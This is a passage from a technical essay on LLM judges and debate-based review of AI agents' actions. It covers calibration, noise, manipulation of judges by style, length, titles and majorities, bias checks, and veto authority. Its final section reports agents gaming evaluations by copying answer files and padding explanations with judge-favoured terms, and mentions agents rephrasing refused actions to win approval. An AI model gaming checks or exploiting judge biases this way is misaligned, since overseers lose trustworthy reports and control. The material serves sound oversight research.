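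This differs from Choi and colleagues' martingale result, in which a flat average belief in the correct answer means that discussion isn't helping. Here, a debate that leaves the average risk score flat may still be separating good actions from bad ones. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds to Choi and colleagues' model a private critique that each agent makes of the discussion. If this critique tends to favour the truth, belief in the correct answer rises from round to round. The proof assumes this tendency, so it doesn't show that a model told to criticise will tend to favour the truth.

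### Whether models update as they should

LLM debaters fail a version of the drift test badly. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round policy debates between pairs of models drawn from a set of ten. After each speech, every debater privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so calibrated answers would average 50% at every stage, and we can detect errors without labels. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance.

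When models debated copies of themselves and the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their stated confidence started at 50% on average but still rose to 57.1%. This overconfidence does less harm in assigned debaters than in a judge, because they don't decide the case, but it is a reason to keep their stated confidence out of the evidence. *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of two models debating questions about cause and effect, found that models were more likely to change their answers when their opponent was more confident. The results don't show whether the confident arguments were better or the models were reacting to the stated confidence itself.

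He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used a finer test that also catches errors which cancel out in the overall average. A rational reasoner's next change of mind should not be predictable from its present opinion, because any predictable change should already be part of that opinion. They therefore fitted a line to many cases:

score change = M × first score + constant

The slope M should be zero. If it is positive, high scores tend to rise relative to low ones, so the changes reinforce the model's first score. With M = 0.1, the change after a first score of 0.9 is on average 0.08 higher than the change after a first score of 0.1.

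Six models forecast events, considered contested opinions from an internet forum and decided whether a conference should accept scientific papers. A separate model read their reasoning and assigned a number to the belief it expressed. When one model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. Results for debates between two copies of a model varied by subject.

| Subject | Debate set-ups with a positive slope | Statistically significant |
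|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 6 of 18 | 0 |
| Contested opinions | 17 of 18 | 4 |
| Paper acceptance | 18 of 18 | 11 |

Set-ups with slopes further from zero also forecast less accurately, although He and colleagues could not establish the same link for paper acceptance. Deciding whether to approve an action is probably more like deciding whether to accept a paper than like forecasting an election, since the first two both require weighing objections against an initial impression, but this is only a guess. A developer can calculate the slope from the judge's scores without any labels.

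A debate can also make a judge less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and models which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. The judges answered before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, which is still not far above guessing, and did not improve after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group also started lower, so part of its gain may come from people who abandoned a wrong belief and then guessed.

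The models knew much more to begin with, and their results were mixed.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the first and last changes were statistically significant. In a further experiment, Carro and colleagues instructed the judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, which is the pattern that a positive slope describes. Gemini 2.5 Pro partly overcame the false belief, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Since the belief came from an instruction, some judges may have been following the prompt rather than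 sticking to an opinion. A sentence in a judge's prompt such as "users usually know what they want" could have a similar effect on reviews of actions.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Once labels exist, the Brier score measures how good the risk scores are. For n actions with scores s and labels y, it is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (s − y)²

A lower error is better, and 0 is perfect. If the backup deletion was bad, a score of 0.30 has an error of (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, and a score of 0.70 has an error of 0.09. Moving from 0.30 to 0.70 reduces the error by 0.40. If the deletion was acceptable, the same move raises the error by 0.40, from 0.09 to 0.49.

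So even a large change improves the Brier score only if the share of bad actions is closer to the later score than to the earlier one. Among actions whose scores move from 0.3 to 0.7, more than half have to be bad. For the move from 0.3 to 0.9, the share has to be above 60%.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, uses the Brier score because it is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a model gets the best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. A Brier score needs to be compared with a baseline. If 1% of actions are bad, a judge who always answers 0.01 scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0, without distinguishing any bad action from a good one.

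Another common measure, expected calibration error, sorts actions into groups with similar scores, compares each group's average score with its share of bad actions, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the groups. Suppose 900 actions score around 0.05 and 4% of them are bad, while 100 score around 0.70 and 40% of them are bad. The error is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039

This looks small even though the scores that would lead to a block are 30 points too high, so it is better to examine the high scores separately. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points out another limit, that this measure captures only calibration, whereas the Brier score also penalises a failure to separate right from wrong.

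Models acting as judges tend to be overconfident, as *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed using 14 models and the JudgeBench benchmark. Overconfident scores can still help identify the more reliable answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading debates. Those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, who made up 27.6% of the sample, were right 75% of the time. That is less often than their scores would imply if read as percentages, but more often than the group as a whole.

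A developer can correct such scores by replacing each one with the share of past actions with that score that turned out to be bad, so that 0.70 becomes 0.40 in the example above. The correction may not work on other tasks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines corrections fitted on one task and applied to another, and treats their failure to transfer as a separate risk. A developer who fitted a correction on file deletions would need newly labeled payments before relying on it for payments.

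A judge may also fail to act on its own score. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) increased the penalty for wrong answers on question-answering benchmarks. The models did not use their confidence to decide when to decline, although it remained as informative as before. This suggests that in action review, ordinary software rather than the judge should compare the risk score with a threshold.

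### The noise check

A language model can give different scores to the same text. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models score answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Of the variation in scores, 55.3% came from differences between the questions and 44.7% from the judges' own randomness. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means repeated scores agree perfectly, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

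To find out how much of a score change could be chance, a developer can have the judge score the same record several times in separate sessions, then do the same with the record and one fixed transcript. Suppose the scores in each set have a standard deviation of 0.08. The difference between one score from each set then has a standard deviation of

√(0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.11

so about 95% of purely random changes fall within 0.22 in either direction. A rise from 0.30 to 0.70 is well outside this range, but a rise to 0.45 is not. Using the average of five scores on each side narrows the range to about 0.10.

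This covers only the judge's randomness. The challenger may find the missing backup in one debate and overlook it in the next, so it also helps to repeat the whole review with new arguments each time. If the score reaches 0.9 in three runs out of ten and stays near 0.3 in the others, the average is 0.48, which is not close to the score of any run. The three high-scoring transcripts may contain a fact that is absent from the other seven, and someone should check it.

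Averages over many actions are steadier than single scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, sampled 200 cases per task and had its judge score each one ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. A drift test can therefore be precise even when individual scores are imprecise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends that developers also vary the wording of the judge's prompt before comparing the judge with people.

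Noise distorts He and colleagues' slope as well. If a first score is high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, even if the judge's opinion hasn't changed. With a reliability of 0.58 and no real updating, the slope would be about −0.42. This bias could hide a judge's tendency to reinforce its first impressions. One remedy is to score each action twice before the debate, using one score as the starting opinion and the other to calculate the change.

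### Four outcomes of the backup review

The same first score of 0.30 could lead to any of these results:

| Outcome | Final score | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Large change, with a checked fact | 0.90 | 21 |
| Large change, with no new fact | 0.70 | 5.4 |
| No change | 0.30 | 1 |
| Quick agreement that the deletion is fine | 0.05 | 0.12 |

In the protocol's version of the case, the score reaches 0.90 because of a dependency that the judge can confirm from the record. A ratio of 21 is plausible if such a dependency is common among bad deletions and very rare among acceptable ones. But the judge had the same entries at its first reading, so part of the change reflects something it overlooked rather than new information. If this happens often, a better first prompt might help the judge catch the problem without a debate.

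Now suppose the challenger writes only that deletion is permanent and that companies have lost everything through careless clean-ups, and the score rises to 0.70. Both statements are true of nearly every delete command, acceptable or not, so they can't justify a ratio of 5.4. Repeating the review wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake, because a judge that overreacts to alarming language may do so every time. An argument that adds no new facts can still deserve weight if it uses entries already in the record to reach a correct conclusion the judge had missed. The judge's written reasons should then name those entries. If they don't, it makes sense to ask the examiner for the state of the other backups before acting on the higher score.

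A score that stays at 0.30 is harder to interpret. The judge may have taken everything into account at the start, the two sides may have offered evidence of equal weight, or the judge may have ignored them both. The transcript helps to distinguish these. The score should have risen if the challenger found a dependency in the record, and fallen if it searched and found none, provided it usually finds one when it exists. An unchanged score doesn't mean the action is safe, since 0.30 still means that roughly three in ten such deletions are bad.

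In the last case, the defender quotes the retention rule, the challenger withdraws at once, and the score drops to 0.05. The judge treats this exchange as about eight times as likely if the deletion is acceptable than if it is bad. But false consensus may also lead a challenger to withdraw when an action is bad. If tests show that it withdraws for 80% of acceptable deletions and 40% of bad ones, a withdrawal is only twice as likely when the deletion is acceptable, and the score should fall to about 0.18.

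Agreement between copies of one model deserves particular caution. Carro and colleagues had panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges discuss their answers after reading a debate. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. A lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, but the difference between the two kinds of three-judge panel could have been due to chance. *CRAwDAD* found that a model's confidence often rises after its opponent persuades it, so confident agreement is not necessarily well-founded. Before accepting the 0.05, the judge should check whether the retention rule answers the withdrawn objection about the newer backups, which it doesn't here.

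## How arguments mislead judges, and how to check for it

A judge's score can change because an argument is longer, comes first or sounds more expert, even when the facts stay the same. Studies have measured this using detective stories, conflicting web sources and comparisons of chatbot answers, not reviews of agents' actions. Their methods apply to agent reviews more easily than their numbers do, because a developer can run most of the same tests on any judge.

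### Style and human judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can move people who judge debates. They took four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side recounted facts from the story, made its accusation and then replied to the other side. Neither could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four ways:

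- Anchoring: the side keeps returning to one early fact and measures everything else against it.
- Fallacies: the side uses faulty reasoning, such as treating two explanations as the only possible ones.
- Jargon: the side describes ordinary facts in legal or technical terms.
- Length: the side adds a second reason, with facts to support it.

The rewrites helped the debater who accused the culprit as often as the one who accused the innocent suspect. With the four originals, there were 68 debates. Each of the study's 369 participants read one debate, without the story, and chose who was guilty. They earned a small bonus for being right.

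| Debate | Participants | Share who chose the first speaker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker's text rewritten | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker's text rewritten | 149 | 49.7% |

The effect is half the difference between the two kinds of rewritten debate:

(66.9 − 49.7) / 2 = 8.6 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Estimates for the separate manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 72 to 76 people saw each one, so the study can't show which ones work.

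Compared with the original debates, the whole shift came from rewriting the second speaker's text. Rewriting the first speaker's text left that side slightly less popular. Only 72 people read the originals, so this may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that any side would gain 8.6 points by changing its style.

The length manipulation also changed more than style, because a second reason with its own facts is extra evidence. A sensible judge should give that evidence some weight.

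The researchers also selected the manipulations for their effect. Six language models first judged every rewritten debate, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if at least one model moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away. Ordinary jargon may therefore have less effect than the study found. But the selection is partly realistic, because a debater trained to win would also keep whatever had worked on judges before.

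The study shows that letting an opponent reply doesn't remove the influence of style. It doesn't show that debate is worse than a single reviewer, because every participant read a debate, and none read only one side or the evidence alone. People who read only a jargon-filled accusation might have been swayed even more.

The rewrites barely changed overall accuracy, because they helped the true accusation as often as the false one. By the paper's figures, people were right in about 51% of the original debates and 52% of the rewritten ones, hardly better than guessing. Style probably matters most when the facts leave the judge this uncertain. In action review, style would do harm if defenders relied on it more when the action is bad, which is plausible because they then have less evidence to cite.

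Participants were also poor at noticing the manipulation. They reported bias in 55% of the rewritten debates and 49% of the originals. The 30% who correctly named the rewritten side were less likely to have chosen it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people who have rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased.

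Relying on physical evidence didn't protect participants either. Those who explained their verdict by such evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other explanations, though much of that gap came from one story in which heel marks in a carpet identified the thief. They still chose the rewritten side 69% of the time, at least as often as everyone else. A judge that cites evidence may still have picked it because one side presented it better.

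### Majorities, titles and confident language

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, studied how model judges respond to social pressure. They wrote 100 questions, each with web sources that mixed safe and hazardous advice. In one question, a database administrator finds a forum post recommending an obsolete encryption protocol. Five agents each read some of the sources, stated a position and argued over 15 turns. An arbiter then read the discussion and all the sources, and chose an answer. The arbiter does a judge's work, but the five agents argue as a group instead of as one challenger and one defender.

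The researchers kept the sources the same but changed who supported the hazardous advice and how. The table shows how often the arbiter adopted that advice when DeepSeek's chat model played every role.

| Discussion | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Most agents support the hazardous advice | 68% | 100% | 2% |
| A "senior" agent supports it | 14% | 86% | 0% |
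| Its supporters sound certain, its opponents cautious | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| A "senior" agent opposes it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three other models did about as badly, with worst results between 87% and 100%. But DeepSeek's model never adopted the hazardous advice when it read the sources alone, with no discussion, so a single reviewer clearly did better than debate in this test.

However, the researchers deliberately made the discussions lopsided. They told the other agents to defer to the senior one, and told the safe side to sound hesitant. The results therefore show how an arbiter responds to a lopsided discussion, not how often discussions become lopsided. Three-role review has one debater on each side, so a majority can form only if the developer adds more debaters or one side abandons its role.

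Mao and colleagues' remedy, *RiskTrace-Debias*, has three parts:

1. Before anyone shows it the discussion, a model reads the question and sources, marks which sources are hazardous and commits to a decision.
2. A filter removes names, titles, claims of certainty and counts of supporters from the discussion. It keeps the arguments and their citations.
3. The arbiter reads the filtered discussion and may depart from the early decision only if the discussion supplies evidence that justifies doing so.

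The remedy cut the worst result to 2% or less on all four models. A test of the remedy's parts gave a higher figure, 5%, for the complete version on DeepSeek's model, so differences of a few points between versions mean little. Removing the early decision had the largest effect, raising the worst result to 16%. With the filter removed, the worst result was 4%.

The early decision is the verdict of a single reviewer, which never adopted hazardous advice. So the remedy mostly returns the system to where it would have been without a debate, yet it still requires the debate and two more model calls. The experiment also had no missed danger that a good objection could have exposed, so it can't show whether the remedy would keep the benefits of debate while providing protection.

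A developer can still borrow the early decision cheaply, as the backup protocol does with its first risk score.

When the arbiter was told to ignore majorities and titles, its adoption of hazardous advice fell to zero, but software couldn't read 81% of its answers in cases where most agents supported that advice. Counting those answers as safe would have hidden the failure.

Outside text that reaches the debaters, or a participant that someone has compromised, can sway a debate as well.

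### Order, length, formatting and family

Researchers have measured model judges' preferences mostly by asking them to choose between two chatbot answers. The simplest test shows each pair in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this with 21 models and calculated

position bias = |share of verdicts for the answer shown first − 0.5|

Each answer appears first once, so a judge with no preference for a position scores 0. The scores were 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's score means that it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

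Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992. Repeating a review can therefore reveal a judge's randomness but not this bias.

A low score doesn't guarantee stable verdicts either, because a judge scores 0 if it favors whichever answer comes first in some pairs and whichever comes second in equally many others. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often reversing the order of the answers changed the verdict. The median was 9% on everyday chatbot questions and 17% on harder ones with objectively correct answers. For Llama 3.3 70B the share rose from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder set.

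By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik showed the judge two identical answers and allowed it to declare a tie. Identical text is easy to recognise, so this test can miss a bias that appears when the answers differ and the choice is hard.

Human judges may favour a position too. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But the accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the stories themselves may explain the difference. The full mysteries don't look harder in the second pair. On the website that published them, 82% and 58% of readers' votes on the real culprit were "guilty" in the first pair, and 66% and 88% in the second. That makes an effect of order more likely, but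 four stories are too few to establish it.

Results on length also conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's verdict in any of their 21 models. Soumik padded answers with filler that added no facts, and compared plain text with the same content in headings, lists and bold type. Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the padded or formatted version, minus the share in which it chose the other. Ties count toward neither share.

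| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Both Gemini models were also in Norman and colleagues' study, so the difference probably comes from the tests. Padding is closer to what a defender with a weak case might do. Soumik used only 50 padded pairs, and newer models may behave differently. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that read both images and text, also found that length biased the judges more than order did.

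Four of the five models preferred formatting more strongly than people did. On 30 of the pairs, these models chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the preference, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but didn't remove it. In action review, software can strip the formatting before the judge reads anything.

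Judges may also favour text from their own model family. *MM-JudgeBias* found that models tended to score their own answers higher. In Soumik's first comparison, which used answers from Gemini and Claude, judges' preferences varied and didn't always favour their own family. This bias is hard to isolate because one model's answers may be better. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a judge from a different family than the system being evaluated.

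Using the same model for the challenger and the defender stops the judge from favouring one of them because of its model family. The judge may still favour the agent's proposals if the agent runs on the judge's own model.

### Six checks on a judge

Each check below except the last changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict. Most can reuse saved arguments, so only the judge has to run again.

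| Check | What to do | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap sides | Let the two debater models exchange roles | The same model tends to win whichever side it argues |
| Swap order | Show the same opening arguments in the opposite order | Scores shift toward whoever comes first or last, or many verdicts change |
| Cap length | Give both sides the same word limit, then pad one side with filler | The score moves toward the padded side |
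| Hide who speaks | Replace model names and titles with neutral labels | The score changes although the arguments haven't |
| Rewrite in neutral style | Have another model restate both arguments plainly | The verdict depends on the original wording |
| Insert known answers | Mix in actions whose correct verdict is known | The judge gets them wrong when the wrong side argues well |

Any change has to be larger than the judge's ordinary randomness before it counts as a bad result.

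Swapping which model challenges and which defends requires new debates, and a difference in how often the judge blocks actions isn't always a fault in the judge. Suppose the judge blocks 45% of 200 actions when model X is the challenger and 30% when model Y is. X may be more persuasive, or it may find more real problems. If most of the extra blocked actions are bad, X is the better challenger.

Swapping the order of the arguments works only for openings that the two sides wrote independently, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers. Averaging the scores from the two orders offsets a steady preference for one position. Soumik instead tested declaring a tie whenever the two orders produced different verdicts. On questions with one clearly better answer, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% because it discarded correct verdicts. The equivalent in action review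 is to escalate every such disagreement to a person, which is sensible for irreversible actions but would waste people's time on routine ones.

A word limit on each objection and each reply is fairer than a tight limit on the whole argument, because one side may have more to explain. In the backup case, the defender can quote the retention rule in a sentence, while the challenger has to explain how incremental backups work. The filler test also needs a counterpart in which someone removes real facts, since a judge that ignores length could be ignoring content too. Soumik's judges passed that test, preferring a complete answer to a shortened one in 88–100% of cases. The longer text should come first in half the pairs. In Soumik's padded set it came first in 34 of 50, and an earlier version of the analysis counted some of the preference for position as a preference for length.

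Hiding the speakers means leaving out labels such as "senior security reviewer" or the name of a model, but the judge should still know that the sides were assigned. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels presenting text as the judge's own or another model's can bias the judge in either direction. A developer can test for this by attaching each label in turn to the same argument and comparing the scores.

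Rewriting an argument in neutral language can distort the evidence. If the defender writes that the company "probably" keeps another copy off-site, removing "probably" turns a guess into a fact. The rewriter should therefore keep real uncertainty and remove only decorative wording, and software can check that every citation remains. Comparing the judge's risk scores for the two versions shows whether it is responding to the wording. For example, the score might be 0.4 when the defender calls the backups "unequivocally eligible for disposal under the governing retention schedule", and 0.8 when the plain version says that they are over 90 days old and the rule allows deletion.

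Known answers show whether such a shift leads to a wrong decision. A developer can pair the backup deletion with a near-identical case in which a newer full backup exists on another disk, then prepare plain and polished arguments that contain the same facts. These risk scores are invented:

| Case | Both sides plain | Defender polished | Challenger polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other full backup (bad) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
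| Full backup elsewhere (acceptable) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If the software blocks actions at 0.7 or above, the polished defence gets the bad deletion approved. The polished challenge doesn't cause a wrongful block at that threshold, but it would at 0.4. Testing polish only on the side that is right would have missed both problems, because polishing that side makes the judge look more accurate.

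One pair of cases is weak evidence. Even with 297 judgments of rewritten debates, Liu and colleagues got an interval of about 3 to 14 points. A developer can get a more precise answer from the same number of judgments by having one judge score every version of each case in separate sessions, so that differences between cases cancel out. The known cases should also resemble the agent's ordinary work, or the judge's results on them may not hold for real actions.

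## Whether the verdict may overrule the agent

Even a judge that passes all of these checks will sometimes be wrong, and the harm from its mistakes depends on its authority. If it can only advise, its mistakes can't spoil a good action, but it also can't stop a bad one.

### Kinds of authority

The table shows what could happen to the backup deletion if the judge objected to it.

| Authority | What happens to the deletion | Main risk |
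|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The agent reads the objection and decides | The agent ignores a correct objection |
| Veto | The command does not run | A mistaken objection leaves the disk full |
| Replacement | An action chosen by the judge runs instead | The judge's action is worse |
| Replacement on proven grounds | The judge's action runs only if software confirms the evidence for it | Software can't confirm every real problem |
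| Escalation | A person decides | The person approves without reading |

Many systems combine several of these. *Auto-review*, the reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, can veto actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a denial comes with reasons and an instruction not to reach the same result by another route. Codex must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end Codex's turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

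The guards in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can also send a tool call back with corrections. If the agent runs out of retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the earlier feedback.

A veto works only if the rest of the software enforces it. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 40 open-source agent systems. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, a policy check refused a harmful click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports that five frameworks for building agents let actions through when the run should have been stopped, for example while it waited for a person's approval. A developer can test for both faults by denying a harmless action and checking that nothing changed.

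### Broad authority and the evidence gate

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compares unrestricted replacement with replacement only on proven grounds. The study uses one reviewer rather than a challenger, a defender and a judge, so it is evidence about a reviewer's authority, not about debate. It tests two small open models on synthetic tasks.

In each task, an agent proposes one of seven options and should pick the best one that meets a fixed requirement. In the spatial tasks, seven imaginary people each prefer a different point in a space of possible policies. The policy must lie within a set distance of one protected person's preference, and the best policy has the smallest total weighted distance from all seven people's preferences. In the portfolio tasks, each option is a set of public projects that must stay within a budget and serve enough of a protected group, and the best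 set has the greatest public benefit.

A proposal can be correct, violate the requirement, or be suboptimal, meaning that it meets the requirement but isn't the best option. Ali prepared one proposal of each kind for 96 spatial tasks and 96 portfolio tasks. The reviewer recommended an option and supplied the figures behind its recommendation. Ali then applied two rules to the same reply:

- Under broad authority, the recommendation takes effect whenever software can read the reply.
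- Under the evidence gate, it takes effect only if the reviewer's figures match the task data and show that the proposal violates the requirement and the recommended option meets it.

With broad authority, each model turned 85 of the 96 correct spatial proposals into worse ones. Under the evidence gate, the models made none worse, because the gate's rule forbids reviewers to change a proposal that meets the requirement. The next table shows how much difference the gate made, as the share of tasks that ended with the best option under the gate minus the share under broad authority, in percentage points.

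| Tasks and reviewer | Correct proposals | Violating proposals | Suboptimal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial, Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

The gate prevented almost no repairs of violations, but it blocked every improvement to a suboptimal proposal. On the spatial tasks there were few improvements to block, since Qwen found the best option in two cases and Mistral in six, but on the portfolio tasks Mistral found it 87.5% of the time.

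Reviewers probably spoiled correct spatial proposals because these tasks were hard for the models. In an earlier version, where only one option met the requirement, broad review ended with the right option about 94% of the time for Qwen and 96% for Mistral. When the models made their own proposals in the harder version, they usually chose the option that was best for the protected person and neglected the other six. A reviewer that made the same mistake would replace a correct proposal with that option. Better reviewers would presumably spoil fewer proposals, so 85 of 96 is a poor guide to the rate in other systems.

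### Which rule does better for a given agent

Whether the gate helps overall depends on what the agent usually proposes. Ali writes π for the share of proposals of each kind and δ for the gate's effect on that kind, which is the figure in the table. The overall effect is

Δ = π(correct) × δ(correct) + π(violating) × δ(violating) + π(suboptimal) × δ(suboptimal)

If each kind makes up a third of the portfolio proposals, the results are

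Qwen: (59.4 − 2.1 − 51.0) / 3 = +2.1 points

Mistral: (40.6 + 0.0 − 87.5) / 3 = −15.6 points

Qwen's gain is small enough to be due to chance, while Mistral clearly does better with broad authority. Now suppose that the agent is usually right, with 80% of its proposals correct, 5% violating and 15% suboptimal:

Qwen: 0.80 × 59.4 + 0.05 × (−2.1) + 0.15 × (−51.0) = about +40 points

Mistral: 0.80 × 40.6 + 0.05 × 0.0 + 0.15 × (−87.5) = about +19 points

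The reviewers are the same in both calculations. Violations aside, the gate does better on portfolios for Qwen when more than 46% of proposals are correct, and for Mistral when more than 68% are. A developer can estimate the share of each kind of proposal by labelling a sample of the agent's real ones, but also needs to measure how the chosen reviewer treats each kind.

The formula measures only whether the final choice is the best one, but breaking the requirement may be much worse than missing the best option. With equal thirds, the gate raised the share of portfolio choices that met the requirement by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral.

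Ali also had each model review its own spatial proposals, few of which were optimal. Compared with no review, Qwen corrected two choices and spoiled seven with broad authority, but corrected one and spoiled none with the gate. Mistral corrected six and spoiled four with broad authority, and the gate changed none of its results. All these proposals came from one type of prompt, so a real agent's mix of proposals may differ.

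### Telling the reviewer that it may leave the action alone

The original instructions always asked the reviewer for a recommendation, though the reviewer could recommend the agent's own proposal. Ali wondered whether this had encouraged needless changes and repeated the test on 48 spatial tasks with three explicit answers: retain, replace and escalate. These are the results with broad authority.

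| | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals spoiled | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Violations repaired | 27 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Suboptimal proposals made optimal | 0 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Suboptimal proposals turned into violations | 0 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

The new option stopped Qwen from spoiling correct proposals, but Qwen left 19 violations in place. Mistral replaced every correct proposal, three of them with violations. With the evidence gate, Mistral spoiled no correct proposals and added no violations, but it lost the 30 improvements. An instruction that restrains one model may have no effect on another, so limiting the reviewer's authority in software is safer.

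Neither model escalated in any of its 144 reviews, although the instructions told them to when they couldn't verify a comparison. The task data contained everything they needed, so escalation was never strictly necessary, but Mistral was wrong too often for its lack of escalations to be reassuring. Software can also trigger escalation automatically, for example when a serious objection remains open.

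Asking for more evidence can also backfire. When Ali required one more figure in the record, software couldn't read 38 of Mistral's 288 replies. An unreadable reply leaves the agent's proposal in force, so the share of violations Mistral repaired fell from 100% to 85%.

### A mechanical rejection outranks a model's approval

Wahi reached a similar conclusion by running systems that automatically rewrite prompts. One model proposes an edit to a prompt, software checks it, and a second model, called the Teacher, grades it. The software limits the number of changes, looks for instructions to use tools, and confirms that the prompt still specifies the expected output. Write M = 1 if the edit passes all the software's checks and T = 1 if the Teacher approves it. The system applies the edit only if

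M = 1 and T = 1

and keeps it only if the score on a set of test cases doesn't fall. A mechanical rejection overrides the Teacher's approval, and the Teacher's approval never overrides a mechanical rejection. The Teacher can still reject an edit that passes the software's checks.

Several failures in production led Wahi to this rule:

- An optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with placeholder text. Software couldn't read the judge's replies and silently entered a score of 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the original scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the ruined prompt as the best one.
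- A faulty label marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge counted this as an error, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.
- Agents found files containing the expected answers and copied them. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% once they had no access to the files.
- An optimizer filled the agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying defects.

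In each case the measured result improved while the work stayed the same or got worse. Similarly, an agent that can rephrase a refused action and try again can win a judge's approval without improving the action. Wahi limits the agent to three attempts, partly because an edit that the Teacher accepts on the third try may only be better tailored to the Teacher.

Over roughly fifty rounds of editing, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. Six were edits that passed the software's checks and that the Teacher approved, but that then lowered the test score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught these six by trying each edit and undoing it when the score fell. A deletion can't be undone, so Wahi's rule lacks this safeguard for irreversible actions.

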